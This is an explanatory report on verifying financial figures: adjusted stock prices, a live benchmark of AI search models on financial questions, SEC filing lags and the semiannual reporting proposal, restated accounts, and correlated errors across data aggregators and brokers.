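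For example, a share might close at $100.00 on March 2, split two for one on March 3 and go ex-dividend on March 5 with a $1.00 dividend. If it closes at $50.00 on March 4, the dividend factor is 49 ÷ 50, or 0.98, and the adjusted close for March 2 is $100.00 × 0.5 × 0.98 = $49.00. If the share goes ex-dividend again on June 5 with another $1.00 dividend, after closing at $50.00 the day before, every earlier adjusted close falls by another 2%.

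| Date | Event | Actual close | Adjusted close, as read on June 4 | Adjusted close, as read on June 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | | $100.00 | $49.00 | $48.02 |
| March 3 | Two-for-one split | $51.00 | $49.98 | $48.98 |
| March 4 | | $50.00 | $49.00 | $48.02 |
| March 5 | $1.00 dividend | $49.50 | $49.50 | $48.51 |
| June 4 | | $50.00 | $50.00 | $49.00 |
| June 5 | $1.00 dividend | $49.60 | | $49.60 |

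A writer who reported on June 4 that the adjusted close for March 2 was $49.00 was right, but a checker who looks it up a day later finds $48.02, a difference large enough to fail a 1% tolerance. Adjusted prices therefore need two dates, the trading day and the day someone read the series. CRSP makes the second date explicit as the "adjustment base date", which its manual defines as the day on which the data are unadjusted and to which the software converts all other data.

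Percentage changes are safer to check. The share rose 2% from March 2 to March 3 in both adjusted columns, because the new factor applies to both days and cancels out.

The word "adjusted" also varies in meaning. *Stock returns on Yahoo Finance* (Gow, 2025) explains that Yahoo's "close" column already adjusts for splits, and its "adjusted" column adjusts for dividends too. Yahoo's "close" for March 2 would be $50.00, and neither column would show the $100.00 that people paid that day. The Japanese exchange group's data service adjusts for splits but not dividends, according to JPX's *How to calculate adjusted prices*, so its "adjusted" price corresponds to Yahoo's "close".

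The two columns differ widely for a company that pays regular dividends. Gow's download lists Coca-Cola at $41.8 in one and $31.5 in the other for January 3, 2017. Coca-Cola pays a dividend every quarter, so the second figure would be lower in a download today.

Gow also found that Yahoo's returns differ slightly from the ones academics use. The standard formula adds the dividend to the day's closing price, giving (C₁ + D) ÷ C₀ − 1. Yahoo subtracts the dividend from the previous close, as Norton does. On November 29, 2024, Coca-Cola closed at $64.08, with a previous close of $64.43 and a dividend of $0.485. The standard formula gives a return of 0.2095%, which matches CRSP, and Yahoo's gives 0.2111%. Gow calls Yahoo's method unorthodox rather than wrong. Norton's derivation supports this, because the same formula follows if the owner reinvests the dividend at the previous close less the dividend.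 The difference is too small to affect most claims, but a check to four decimal places would require knowing which formula the writer used.

A missing dividend causes a more serious error. Norton examined SHY, an iShares fund of short-term US government bonds that paid two dividends in December 2007. Its price fell from $82.50 to $82.19 over the month, but with the dividends its owners gained 0.3%. Yahoo's data lacked the second dividend, $0.2794 on December 27, so its adjusted prices showed a loss for the month. The loss calculated from the prices and the remaining dividend is about 0.04%. The omission would also have raised every adjusted price before December 27 by about 0.3%. A checker relying on Yahoo's adjusted prices would have rejected a true claim that SHY gained money that month. Norton recommends taking dividends from the fund company's own website.

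### A test whose answers change every day

Most tests of financial question answering have a fixed answer key, which soon goes out of date if the questions concern current prices. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead stores each question as a program that queries a professional financial data service and extracts one value from the response. The question's wording never changes and refers to time only in relative terms, such as "the most recent trading day". A daily job updates the dates in the programs, reruns the programs and saves the new answers with the exact queries and observation dates. A language model worded the questions when the researchers built the test but has no part in the daily update. The researchers left out minute-by-minute prices because two updates on the same day would have given different answers.

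Using ordinary web search, without access to the professional data service, six models answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7%, Claude Opus 5 76.2%, Step 5 Preview and GPT-6 Astra 74.5% each, GLM-5.3 73.3% and Kimi K3 70.9%. Wang and colleagues didn't run the same models with the service, so it is unclear how many of the remaining questions the models could have answered with licensed data.

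The results may not carry over to other markets. The 153 questions used to analyze changing answers are all in Chinese, and each needs only one lookup. They cover shares in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States, as well as funds, indices and interest rates. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded the answers and could have misjudged some. Outsiders can't freely query the data service, so they can't independently rerun the programs. Any error in the service also becomes an error in the answer key.

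#### How long an answer lasts

Wang and colleagues compared the saved answers for September 14, 15 and 16, 2026. Of the 109 questions that had an answer on all three days, 76 had answers that changed at least once. The answers to all 18 questions about US share trading changed, while official interest rates hardly moved.

A model that repeated the previous day's correct answers would have failed 66 of the 109 questions on September 15 and 68 the next day, even with the test's allowance for small differences. Most of the answers went out of date within a day, so memorizing the answer key would have helped a model little.

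Four of the answers from September 14 were wrong on September 15 but correct again on September 16. One was the daily price change of a Hong Kong share, which was −0.01, 0.005 and −0.005 Hong Kong dollars over the three days. Rounded to two decimals, these became −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01, so the first day's answer was correct on the third day only because of rounding. A source can therefore match today's figure and still be out of date, and a training reward based on such matches would sometimes favour stale evidence.

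A model's overall score can stay the same while it gets different questions right. On 85 questions that Wang and colleagues tracked separately, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 right on both September 14 and September 16, but 11 answers had changed from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right.

#### Three dates behind one answer

Each answer in LiveSearch has three dates, which often differ: the day of the test, the last day of data requested, and the day the returned value describes. For US shares on Monday, September 14, the program requested data up to Friday, September 11, the last session with final prices. A Chinese deposit rate was 1.30% on all three test days, a value that dated from January 15 but was still current.

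An unchanged answer can come from a new observation with the same value or from an old observation that still applies, and you can't tell which from the number alone. On 17 questions, the data service returned a newer observation but the answer stayed the same. Rounding can also hide a change. One Hong Kong share opened at 0.039 dollars and later at 0.038, but the answer key had 0.04 for both.

#### Why the models failed

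The models typically ran several searches and compared two or three pages before answering, so they rarely failed because they searched too little. But the pages they found often had a slightly different figure from the one in the question.

Adjustment methods caused some of the errors. Several questions asked for adjusted prices of Hong Kong shares, and the models either took them from websites that adjusted differently or recalculated them from a list of splits. To get the total value of a day's trading in a US share, models multiplied the number of shares traded by the closing price. This only approximates the total, because most of those shares traded at other prices.

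Illiquid shares, which can go days without a trade, caused others. In the answer key, the "latest trading session" of such a share meant the last day it traded, while the models reported the most recent calendar day on a public page, with zero volume. The models' reading has some basis, since the proposed NYSE rule would assign an official close to a day without trades.

The remaining errors came from second-hand figures. When asked for the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some models gave 1.247%, from an aggregator, while others found the official figure, 1.2439%. LiveSearch counted 1.247% as wrong, but the relative difference is only about 0.25%, so a grader using the 1% tolerance in *FinLFQA* would have accepted both.

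## Delays and later revisions in company filings

A US company's accounts are free on EDGAR, but they appear weeks after the period they describe, and the company can revise them later. It may therefore be too early to check a claim about last quarter's profit, and an older claim that was correct when written may not match later filings.

### Filing deadlines

The filing lag is the time between the end of a reporting period and the public filing of its figures. The SEC limits this lag based on company size, which it measures mainly by public float (the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold). A company with a float of at least $700 million is generally a "large accelerated filer". One with a float between $75 million and $700 million is usually an "accelerated filer" if its annual revenue is at least $100 million. Other companies, including those in their first year on the public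 market, get the longest deadlines.

| Report | Large accelerated filers | Accelerated filers | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 10-K (annual) | 60 days after year-end | 75 days | 90 days |
| Form 10-Q (quarterly) | 40 days after quarter-end | 40 days | 45 days |
| Form 8-K (current events) | Usually 4 business days after the event | The same | The same |

A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. A company that can't finish in time can file a notice, Form 12b-25, to get five more days for a 10-Q or fifteen for a 10-K. The size categories may change, since Ropes & Gray's *Capital Markets & Governance Insights* (2026) lists a separate SEC proposal for a "major overhaul" of the reporting framework.

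Companies file only three 10-Qs a year because, as the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) explains, the annual report covers the fourth quarter. To get fourth-quarter profit from the filings, a checker usually has to subtract profit for the first nine months from profit for the full year. This works for profit in dollars but only approximately for earnings per share, because the average number of shares differs between the two periods.

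Large investment managers report their holdings of US-listed shares on Form 13F, due 45 days after the end of each calendar quarter. If a manager files on the last day allowed, its newest list on May 14 still shows its holdings as of December 31. The form can therefore show that a fund owned a share on a past date, but a claim that the fund owns it now is hard to check. The form also omits short positions, which are bets that a share will fall.

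The European Union and the United Kingdom both stopped requiring quarterly reports in the 2010s. Listed companies there have three months to publish a half-year report and four months to publish an annual one. A German company can therefore publish its January to June results as late as September 30, about seven weeks after a large American company must file its second-quarter 10-Q. Foreign companies listed in New York generally have to file only one interim report a year with the SEC, due within six months of the end of the half-year.

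### What an earnings release leaves out

The earnings release usually comes before the 10-Q, and the NYSE requires a listed company to publish the release as soon as its interim accounts are available. It normally gives revenue, profit, earnings per share and condensed accounts, often with adjusted earnings and a forecast.

An earnings release usually leaves out most of the notes to the accounts, and it need not cover legal proceedings or changes in the company's risks. It also lacks the certifications that the chief executive and chief financial officer sign for a 10-Q. An outside accountant must review the accounts in a 10-Q before the company files it, although a review is much narrower than an audit. A release needs no such review, and its figures carry no XBRL tags, so a program has to read them from the text.

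Companies generally "furnish" an earnings release to the SEC on Form 8-K instead of "filing" it, mainly to limit their legal liability, according to the accounting firm Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, seldom contains earnings news that the release didn't, but it provides a standardized record for comparing companies, according to Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News, So Why Keep It?*. The release is good evidence for a headline figure like Kesterfield's earnings per share, but checking a claim about a lawsuit may require waiting for the 10-Q.

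### One quarter, day by day

Suppose Kesterfield announces a profit of $145 million for the first quarter of 2027, or $0.58 a share. A week later, it settles a lawsuit for $5 million after tax over a pump that failed in February. Because the failure happened before March 31 and the company hasn't yet filed its accounts, accounting rules put the cost in the first quarter. The profit in the 10-Q is therefore $140 million, or $0.56 a share.

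| Date | Event | Record of first-quarter earnings |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2027 | The quarter ends | None, only forecasts |
| April 28 | Kesterfield publishes its release | The release, with $0.58 |
| May 6 | Kesterfield files its 10-Q | The 10-Q, with $0.56 |
| May 10 | Deadline for the 10-Q | The 10-Q |
| August 9 | Deadline for the second-quarter 10-Q | Also the six-month total minus the second quarter |
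| February 29, 2028 | Deadline for the 10-K | Audited accounts for the whole year, usually without a separate first quarter |
| May 10, 2028 | Deadline for the next first-quarter 10-Q | The 2027 quarter again, as a comparison |

On April 20, a checker should mark the claim "Kesterfield earned $0.58 a share in the first quarter" as unresolved, even if every analyst forecasts $0.58. The release on April 30 supports the claim, but from May 6 the 10-Q refutes it, although "Kesterfield announced earnings of $0.58" remains true. A verifier that saved its April 30 verdict without rechecking would keep approving the wrong figure.

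### The proposal to make quarterly reports optional

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed to let companies replace their three 10-Qs with one semiannual report, Form 10-S. Each year a company would choose by ticking a box on the cover of its 10-K, and the choice would bind it for the coming fiscal year. The 10-S would contain the same kinds of information as a 10-Q, but for six months. It would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends, which Deloitte calculates as August 9 or August 14 for companies that use the calendar year.

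If Kesterfield chose this option for 2027, it could wait until August 9, 131 days after the first quarter ended, to report that quarter's results. The filing would not have to separate the first two quarters. A half-year profit of $300 million could mean $140 million in the first quarter and $160 million in the second, or the reverse. Third-quarter results would likewise be combined into the second-half total, as fourth-quarter results are already combined into the full-year total.

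Companies could still publish quarterly earnings releases voluntarily. A release would then be the only public record of the quarter, and under current rules no accountant would have to review it. The SEC asked for comments on whether to require companies to file these releases and have them reviewed.

If a company reported semiannually one year and returned to quarterly reports the next, its first 10-Q would have to include figures for the same quarter of the previous year for comparison. A large company's first-quarter figures could therefore first appear in a filing about 405 days after the quarter ended.

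From 1955 to 1970, US companies filed one interim report a year, the semiannual Form 9-K, which included a few items from the income statement and no detailed balance sheet. Someone checking a company's profit for the spring of 1962 may therefore find no quarterly filing, only a newspaper report or an old announcement.

#### The case for the option

The SEC argues that companies would prepare interim accounts once a year instead of three times and could spend the savings on their business. Managers would also have more time for strategy, and lower costs might persuade more companies to go public. Some investors may care little about quarterly accounts. A biotechnology company with no revenue, for example, depends more on its clinical trials than on its spending in one quarter.

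In Bloomberg Government's *Push to End Quarterly Reports Points to Waning Investor Clout*, the packaging company Ball complains that the 10-Q cycle is time-consuming, costly and distracting for managers. In a 2019 Nasdaq survey that the SEC cites, 75% of 183 listed companies thought they or their investors would benefit from semiannual reporting.

The SEC estimates annual benefits of about $394 million and costs of about $159 million, according to an analysis by the investment industry group MFA (2026). That is a net benefit of about $235 million a year across the whole market.

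#### The case against it

CCMR (2026), a research group that studies capital-market regulation, expects less frequent reporting to bring minimal savings in compliance costs and create costly gaps between what insiders and outsiders know. It also doubts that the change would cure short-termism, in which managers sacrifice long-term growth to improve the next set of results. It thinks any short-termism probably comes from a mixture of market forces that the filing schedule may not affect.

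*Shadow SEC Statement No. 8* (2026), by a group of legal scholars on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the EU and UK are a poor guide to how semiannual reporting would work in the United States. US companies, unlike those in the EU and UK, have no general duty to announce important new information promptly, so investors depend more on their periodic reports. Form 8-K partly fills this gap by requiring prompt disclosure of listed events, but a weak quarter is not itself one of them.

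Investors could also demand compensation for the added uncertainty. David Becher of Drexel University told Bloomberg Government that financial models would be less well calibrated, share prices might become more volatile, and lenders might charge a risk premium.

The two sides disagree most about whether voluntary releases would fill the gap. The academics whose comment letter Rice Business discusses favor letting companies choose, provided the SEC keeps its safeguards on voluntary disclosure, such as Regulation FD, which bars companies from giving important information to selected investors first. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, surveyed more than 2,500 members. About 70% opposed letting companies choose how often to report, and nearly 85% worried about comparing companies on different schedules. Respondents to both surveys have a stake in the outcome, since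 analysts would lose data they now get free and the companies in Nasdaq's survey would save money. But the analysts' worry about comparability applies directly to checking claims, because verifying that Kesterfield grew faster than a rival last quarter requires a quarterly figure from both.

MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original public comment letters opposed the SEC's semi-annual reporting proposal as of August 8, 2026. The count comes from Zach (2026), *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker*. People who object to a rule have more reason to write than people who don't mind it, so the percentage is a poor estimate of public opinion. It also doesn't show how many companies would choose the new form.

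The SEC does not appear to have adopted its rule on semiannual reporting. Corporate Compliance Insights found no final version on August 10, but cited *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the agency would probably go ahead in some form. On November 24, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal, and four professors thought the SEC had overstated its benefits. According to the CFA Institute, semiannual reporting could begin as soon as 2027 if the SEC adopts the rule.

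### Companies that file nothing

Most American companies are private and never file accounts with the SEC. A company generally has to start filing when it lists its shares, sells securities in a registered offering or acquires a very large number of shareholders. Companies that raise up to $75 million a year from the public under an exemption called Regulation A have lighter requirements. They file an unreviewed half-year report within 90 days and an annual report within 120, but only 448 companies filed the half-year form in 2025. In Britain, private companies have to file annual accounts at a public registry, although small ones can leave out much of the detail.

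For other private companies, a checker has to rely on what the company or its investors choose to announce. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, is a useful case because it later published accounts. When it announced a funding round in September 2025, it said its "run-rate revenue" had passed $5 billion in August. A run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. No accounting standard defines it, so companies can differ in which month they use and which sales they count.

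A run rate of $5 billion works out to $1.25 billion a quarter, so a claim in late 2025 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been $1.4 billion was plausible. But an outsider could not have confirmed that figure or ruled out $1.6 billion. The company's securities filing of November 2, 2026 confirmed the $1.4 billion figure more than a year after the quarter ended. Fortune (November 2026), in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...", gives the filed revenue as $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion for the same quarter of 2026.

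The filing also helps check looser claims, such as one a writer might make by multiplying the third-quarter revenue of $17 billion by four and saying that Anthropic "makes $68 billion a year". The growth rates in Fortune's report imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, so Anthropic had taken in only about $33 billion in nine months. Claims about its losses should specify which loss they mean. The third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, while the net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares).

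#### What a private valuation means

The same September 2025 announcement valued Anthropic at $183 billion "post-money", including the $13 billion that investors put in. A post-money valuation is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares after the deal, usually including shares that employees may still receive. The investors paid $13 billion for about 7% of the company, and the valuation applies their share price to the other 93%.

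This figure shows what some investors agreed to pay for one kind of share on one date, not what the whole company would fetch in a sale. New investors usually receive preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company sells for a low price. An employee's ordinary share may therefore be worth less than a preferred share, even though the calculation values both at the same price. The figure also stays fixed until the next deal, however much the business changes.

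A checker can use the funding announcement to support the claim that investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025, but not the stronger claim that the company is worth $183 billion. Form D, the SEC's notice of a private share sale, helps little because it records how much money the company raised but not the valuation.

### Figures that change after filing

Filed figures can change because the company corrects an error in accounts it has already published, which is called a restatement. If investors should no longer rely on the old accounts, the company has to announce this on Form 8-K within four business days, often before it has worked out the correct figures. A claim that matches the old accounts then stays unresolved until the correct figures are published, which may take months. For smaller errors, the company may correct the old figure only when it next appears as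 a comparison in a later filing, so a checker who reads only the original filing will miss the correction.

Figures can also change when nobody has made a mistake. In a reclassification, a company moves an amount from one line of its accounts to another and restates earlier years to match. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) gives an example from the financing section of Apple's cash flow statement. The figures below are for fiscal 2020, in millions of dollars, with money paid out in brackets.

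| Line | Annual report for fiscal 2021 | Annual report for fiscal 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds from issuing common stock | 880 | No such line |
| Other | (126) | 754 |
| Cash used in financing activities | (86,820) | (86,820) |

In the newer report, Apple stopped showing its $880 million in stock proceeds separately and added them to "other", which changed that line from an outflow of $126 million to an inflow of $754 million. The total stayed the same, and both figures were correct when filed. If a writer gives "other" as −$126 million, a checker who opens only the newer report will wrongly reject it. The checker has to specify which report the verdict is based on.

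Comparisons over several years are riskier. An annual report generally shows three years of income and cash flows and two balance sheets, and companies don't update the years that have dropped out. Apple's "other" line for fiscal 2019 was −$105 million in the 2021 report, the last to include that year. A table that takes each year from the newest report available would show a jump to $754 million in 2020, but that figure includes stock proceeds and the 2019 figure doesn't. Adding the 2019 proceeds of $781 million gives a comparable $676 million, so the real increase was $78 million.

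XBRL tags don't reliably identify the same line across years, because companies can change a line's tag as well as its name. Netflix, for example, moved its deferred revenue to a new tag when an accounting standard changed. A note to the accounts may describe a reclassification in words, but no rule requires a machine-readable list of which old lines became which new ones. Martin therefore infers the changes from the years that consecutive reports both cover. If a line has vanished and a neighboring line has risen by exactly its amount in the shared year, the neighbor probably absorbed it. If nothing else has changed, the line probably just ended. When several explanations fit the numbers, Martin's program chooses the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the filings.

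Some changes are errors in the filing. Palantir once attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines. EDGAR accepts filings whose totals don't add up, so Martin measured how often totals do add up in 2,826 annual reports from 200 randomly chosen companies. The reports declared 104,408 totals along with the lines that should add up to them, and 87.7% of these totals added up exactly. Allowing for rounding and for figures that the company had broken down by product or division raised this to 89.8%. Among totals whose parts all had numbers, 98.7% added up, so most failures came from a missing part, such as a line the company had left blank that year, rather than a wrong number.

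## Errors in free financial websites and why agreement between them can mislead

A web search for Kesterfield's earnings will probably turn up a free aggregator before the 10-Q. The aggregator's figure may have passed through two or three companies since the filing, and each can introduce an error. A checker who can't get the original record often looks at several such sites and trusts the figure that most of them give. The reliability of this method depends on how often the sites are wrong and whether they tend to make the same errors.

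### Fifty-five websites in July 2011

The best baseline, though old, is *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2012), which compared 16 figures for each of 1,000 US stocks across 55 websites. The researchers collected the data every weekday in July 2011, an hour after the market closed, to limit differences in timing.

The sites mostly agreed on closing prices. On the day the researchers examined most closely, the sites gave an average of 1.14 different values for a stock's previous close, but 5.43 for earnings per share, 6.39 for market capitalization and 6.89 for the price-to-earnings ratio. An exchange publishes one closing price, while each site or its supplier chooses which earnings and share count to use in a ratio.

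The disagreement counts are probably too high for large companies, because the researchers treated two values as the same only if they differed by less than about 1% of the median for all companies. If the median company was worth $1 billion, two sites that valued a $300 billion company $50 million apart would count as disagreeing, although the gap is less than 0.02% of the company's value.

A site's accuracy was the share of its figures that matched a set of reference answers, and the average was 0.86. StockSmart, which had stopped updating on June 1, scored 0.06. The other sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. Google Finance scored 0.94, Yahoo Finance 0.93, Nasdaq 0.92 and MSN Money 0.91. Bloomberg's public website scored lower, at 0.83, probably because it defined earnings per share, the P/E and the dividend yield differently.

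For 200 of the stocks, Li and colleagues set the reference answer to the most common value among Nasdaq, Yahoo, Google, MSN Money and Bloomberg, using only figures that at least three of them provided. The 0.86 measures agreement with these popular websites, not with exchanges or company filings. If Bloomberg alone had used diluted earnings, it would have been marked wrong for every company whose basic and diluted figures differed, even though its figures were correct. If three of the five sites had shared an error, the error would have been counted as the correct answer.

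### How free sites go wrong

Li and colleagues examined 25 figures by hand to find out why the sites disagreed. They chose 20 at random and added the five with the most conflicting values.

| Cause | Share of conflicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another definition | 46% | A quarterly dividend where other sites give the annual one |
| Stale data | 34% | A value that is hours or days old |
| Plain mistake | 11% | A wrong value with no visible cause |
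| Wrong company | 6% | Another company's trading volume under a reused ticker |
| Wrong unit | 3% | 76 billion instead of 76 million |

These percentages are consistent with a total of 35 conflicts, so a second unit error would have roughly doubled the percentage in the last row. The order of the top two causes is also uncertain because they account for only about 16 and 12 cases.

Websites can define even simple figures differently. A stock's 52-week low, for example, may or may not include the current day. Earnings leave more room for choice. BetterInvesting's *Will I see differences in the fundamental data*, a help page for amateur investors, explains that each data provider has its own method of removing one-time events from earnings, and recommends comparing the result with the company's 10-Q and 10-K. A site that uses a different definition will usually differ from the others in the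 same figure for many companies, while a typing error affects only one, so someone who checks a single company can't see the pattern.

About two thirds of the stale values were hours old, and the rest were days old. Such errors still get into professional work. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on ranking stocks by computer, reports that an old quote from a data vendor remained in several consecutive rounds of the authors' trading signals. The paper recommends treating any quote older than one trading session as missing. This rule is sensible for a heavily traded share, but for an illiquid one it would discard a price that is still the latest.

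A ticker can lead to the wrong company because exchanges reuse tickers. After the software company Sybase left the market, a few sites matched its old ticker, SY, to Salvepar, a French investment company. Ten discontinued tickers like SY caused most of the disagreement over trading volume. When Li and colleagues removed them, the average deviation from the most common value fell from 296% to 28%. Switching to another identifier doesn't fully solve the problem, because CUSIP codes, which identify North American securities, also change over time (*Institutional Equity Holdings Prediction Using Node Affinities of Dynamic Graphs*, 2026). Checking the company's name and the date along with the code is safer.

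Unit errors are usually the easiest to catch. If a site lists a company's market capitalization as a thousand times its share price multiplied by its share count, the site has almost certainly reported millions as billions.

The remaining mistakes are harder to detect. *XBRL Data Quality of SEC Filings in EDGAR*, an article by the XBRL software vendor Altova, describes sites that listed different total liabilities for the company with the ticker SWC, $468 million and $486 million, because somebody had swapped two digits. Swapping two neighboring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine (here, 18), so bookkeepers use this to test for such errors. The test doesn't detect omissions, such as the dividend that Norton found missing from Yahoo's adjusted prices for a bond fund.

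### Later measurements

Later studies are narrower, but several compare websites with an original record instead of with each other.

Boritz and No (2020), in *How significant are the differences in financial data*, compared XBRL filings with Yahoo Finance, Google Finance and Compustat, a paid database of company accounts. According to Liu (2020), in *Data Quality Problems Troubling Business and Financial Researchers*, an earlier study by the same researchers took 150 XBRL filings from 75 companies and looked for each figure in Compustat. 6,279 figures matched, 677 didn't and 7,207 were missing from Compustat. The mismatches were 4.8% of all the figures but 9.7% of those in Compustat, so the error rate depends very much on whether missing figures are counted. The second rate matters more to someone who has found a figure and wants to know whether to trust it.

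In 2015, Altova compared the balance sheets that three free websites (Google, Yahoo and the broker Fidelity) gave for about 6,700 companies. All three sites gave the same total assets for at least 94% of the companies. They agreed on receivables (money owed by customers) for only 35%, and on accounts payable (money owed to suppliers) for 2.4%. Altova had to combine some lines to make the sites comparable, which may have added to the disagreement.

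Still, the sites clearly sorted the same items differently. Fidelity divided General Electric's investment securities between two lines in a way the filing didn't explain, and the lines on Google's version didn't add up to its total. Altova's matching suggests that Yahoo was also inconsistent from one filing to the next, counting unpaid sales commissions as short-term debt in 30 filings, as accounts payable in 25 and as other liabilities in four. Totals that an aggregator copies directly from a filing are therefore much safer to use than the items that make them up.

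Recent evidence on closing prices is reassuring but limited. *VOLatility Archive for Realized Estimates (VOLARE)* (2026) built daily Microsoft prices for 2023 from individual trades and found no material difference from Yahoo's. Microsoft is one of the most heavily traded shares in the world, so this is close to the best case for a free site.

AI systems that search the web still struggle with company figures. The search agent that Chen and colleagues tested found conflicting figures on aggregators such as Macrotrends and StockAnalysis. It scored 0.19 on questions about single figures and 0.54 on questions that asked it to compare companies, sometimes as many as nine. It did better on comparisons partly because a wrong figure often leaves the ranking unchanged. It may also have guessed some answers correctly, since the questions named the candidates. A claim that one company is larger than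 another can therefore be correct even when the revenue figures behind it are wrong.

### What agreement would prove if sites were independent

Suppose five sites each have a 0.86 chance of being right about a figure, each value is simply right or wrong, and one site's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right when exactly three, exactly four or all five sites are right, so its probability of being right is

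10 × 0.86³ × 0.14² + 5 × 0.86⁴ × 0.14 + 0.86⁵ ≈ 0.978.

A majority vote among five mediocre sites would be more accurate than the best site in the 2011 study if the five made their errors independently. But if three of them copy one supplier, those three always give the same answer and decide the vote, so the majority is right only when the supplier is, which is 86% of the time.

| The five sites | Chance that the majority is right |
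|---|---|
| All independent | 97.8% |
| Two share a supplier, three are independent | 94.7% |
| Three share a supplier | 86.0% |
| All share a supplier | 86.0% |

Agreement between independent sites is convincing partly because a figure can be wrong in many ways. Two people who mistype $0.63 will rarely type the same wrong number. But two sites can reach the same misleading figure without copying if, for instance, both divide the share price by adjusted earnings and call the result "P/E".

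In the 2011 data, the sites' errors were far from independent. A typical figure appeared on about 36 of the 55 sites. If each site had been right 86% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 100,000 figures. But the most common value differed from the reference answer 9.2% of the time, so the errors must have clustered on the same figures.

Broad agreement was still informative. For 73% of the figures, more than half of the sites gave the same value, and that value matched the reference answer 98% of the time. When the most common value appeared on only about a tenth of the sites, it matched 43% of the time. These rates may overstate how reliable agreement is, because the reference answers came from a vote among five popular sites, and a value that appears on most websites is also likely to win that vote.

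### Copies that look like confirmation

Eleven of the 55 sites had the same layout and almost identical data, all from a market data company called Financial Content. A reader who checked a figure on all eleven would therefore have consulted only one source. Their accuracy was fairly good, at 0.92. Two other sites, which had announced a merger in 2009, also shared their data, but their accuracy was only 0.75.

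Two sites that look different can get their data from the same supplier. Xignite, which sells data to other businesses, licenses its US and Canadian figures from Morningstar, so an app that buys from Xignite may agree with a Morningstar page because both have the same source. StockOracle, a stock analysis site, gets its company accounts from FactSet. *Lost in Standardization* found that FactSet's figures often differ from those in company filings. A supplier passes any such differences on to all its customers.

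Shared mistakes can reveal a common source. TradingView's *Why does Financial Data differ from other sources?* says that the charting site's data provider takes account of "emerging IASC standards". StockOracle's page on its FactSet data mentions "emerging IASC guidelines". The IASC, an international accounting body, was replaced in 2001. Two writers are unlikely to have chosen the same outdated reference independently, so both passages probably come from one supplier's text. This is only circumstantial evidence that the figures also share a source, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between the two sites as independent confirmation.

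A copied error can also survive for years in data that many people use. Qlib, a free toolkit for researching stocks, includes a list of the companies in the CSI 500, an index of Chinese shares. *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (2026) found that the list includes the index itself as a member from January 2007 to June 2012. A script from another project, AlphaGen, takes its membership lists from Qlib, so a researcher who compared the two would find the same error in both. The paper found no report of the error among the problems Qlib's users had posted.

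#### The same wrong price from two property brokers

*Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of shared errors. It compared home sales data from two large data brokers, ATTOM and Cotality, with official records in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. For sales from 2018 to 2021, 1,976 of ATTOM's prices and 1,919 of Cotality's were off by more than 5%, or about 1.5% of the sales the researchers could match for each broker.

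The two brokers were both wrong on 1,512 sales, and in 99.8% of those cases they gave the same wrong price. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on fewer than 30 sales. Someone who checked one broker's price against the other's would have missed about three quarters of the errors.

More than half of the wrong prices were two thirds of the true price, which suggests that brokers used the wrong tax rate. When a county doesn't supply a sale price, a broker may estimate it from the tax on the sale. If the tax was $3,000 and the rate was 1%, the home sold for $300,000. A broker who used a neighboring town's rate of 1.5% would get $200,000.

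The brokers may share these errors because a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Cotality, under its former name, to supply data to ATTOM. Smith and colleagues can't rule out that both companies instead used the same estimation method. Either way, the second broker's figure adds almost no evidence, so a checker can learn more from the original record. The researchers looked up the deeds for 37 disputed prices from each broker, and the county's figure matched the deed in 33 cases for Cotality and 36 for ATTOM.

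Home sales data is more like company accounts data than share prices. Suppliers of home sales and company accounts data have to interpret many inconsistent documents before selling the result, while a stock exchange reports its closing prices more uniformly than thousands of local offices report home sales.

### Weighting sites and removing copies

A checker can give reliable sites more weight and count a group of sites that copied the same data as one source.

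When Li and colleagues removed copies by keeping only one site from each of the two groups they had found, the accuracy of the most common value rose from 0.908 to 0.923, eliminating about one error in six. The gain was modest because most of the copied data were good and removing copies does not address definitions that independent sites share. In a parallel test on flight times, where most of the copying involved less accurate sites, the same step raised accuracy from 0.864 to 0.927.

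Weighting the sites is less dependable. Most methods start by giving every site equal weight and taking a vote. They then give more weight to the sites that agreed with the result, vote again, and repeat until the weights settle. If sites that copied the same wrong figure win the first vote, later rounds can give them more weight and the correct sites less.

Li and colleagues tested 15 alternatives to a simple vote on the stock data. Without outside information about the sites' accuracy, only five beat the vote's score of 0.908, and the worst scored 0.764. The best scored 0.930, the same as the best single site. It gave each site a separate weight for each kind of figure, so a site's prices could count for more than its P/E ratios. Most methods did best with about five good sites and got worse as more were added.

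A method that also tried to automatically detect copying scored 0.892, worse than a simple vote. It reasonably treated shared errors as a sign of copying, but it counted values very close to the truth as errors, so two sites that both rounded 7,528,396 to 7.5 million could look like copiers.

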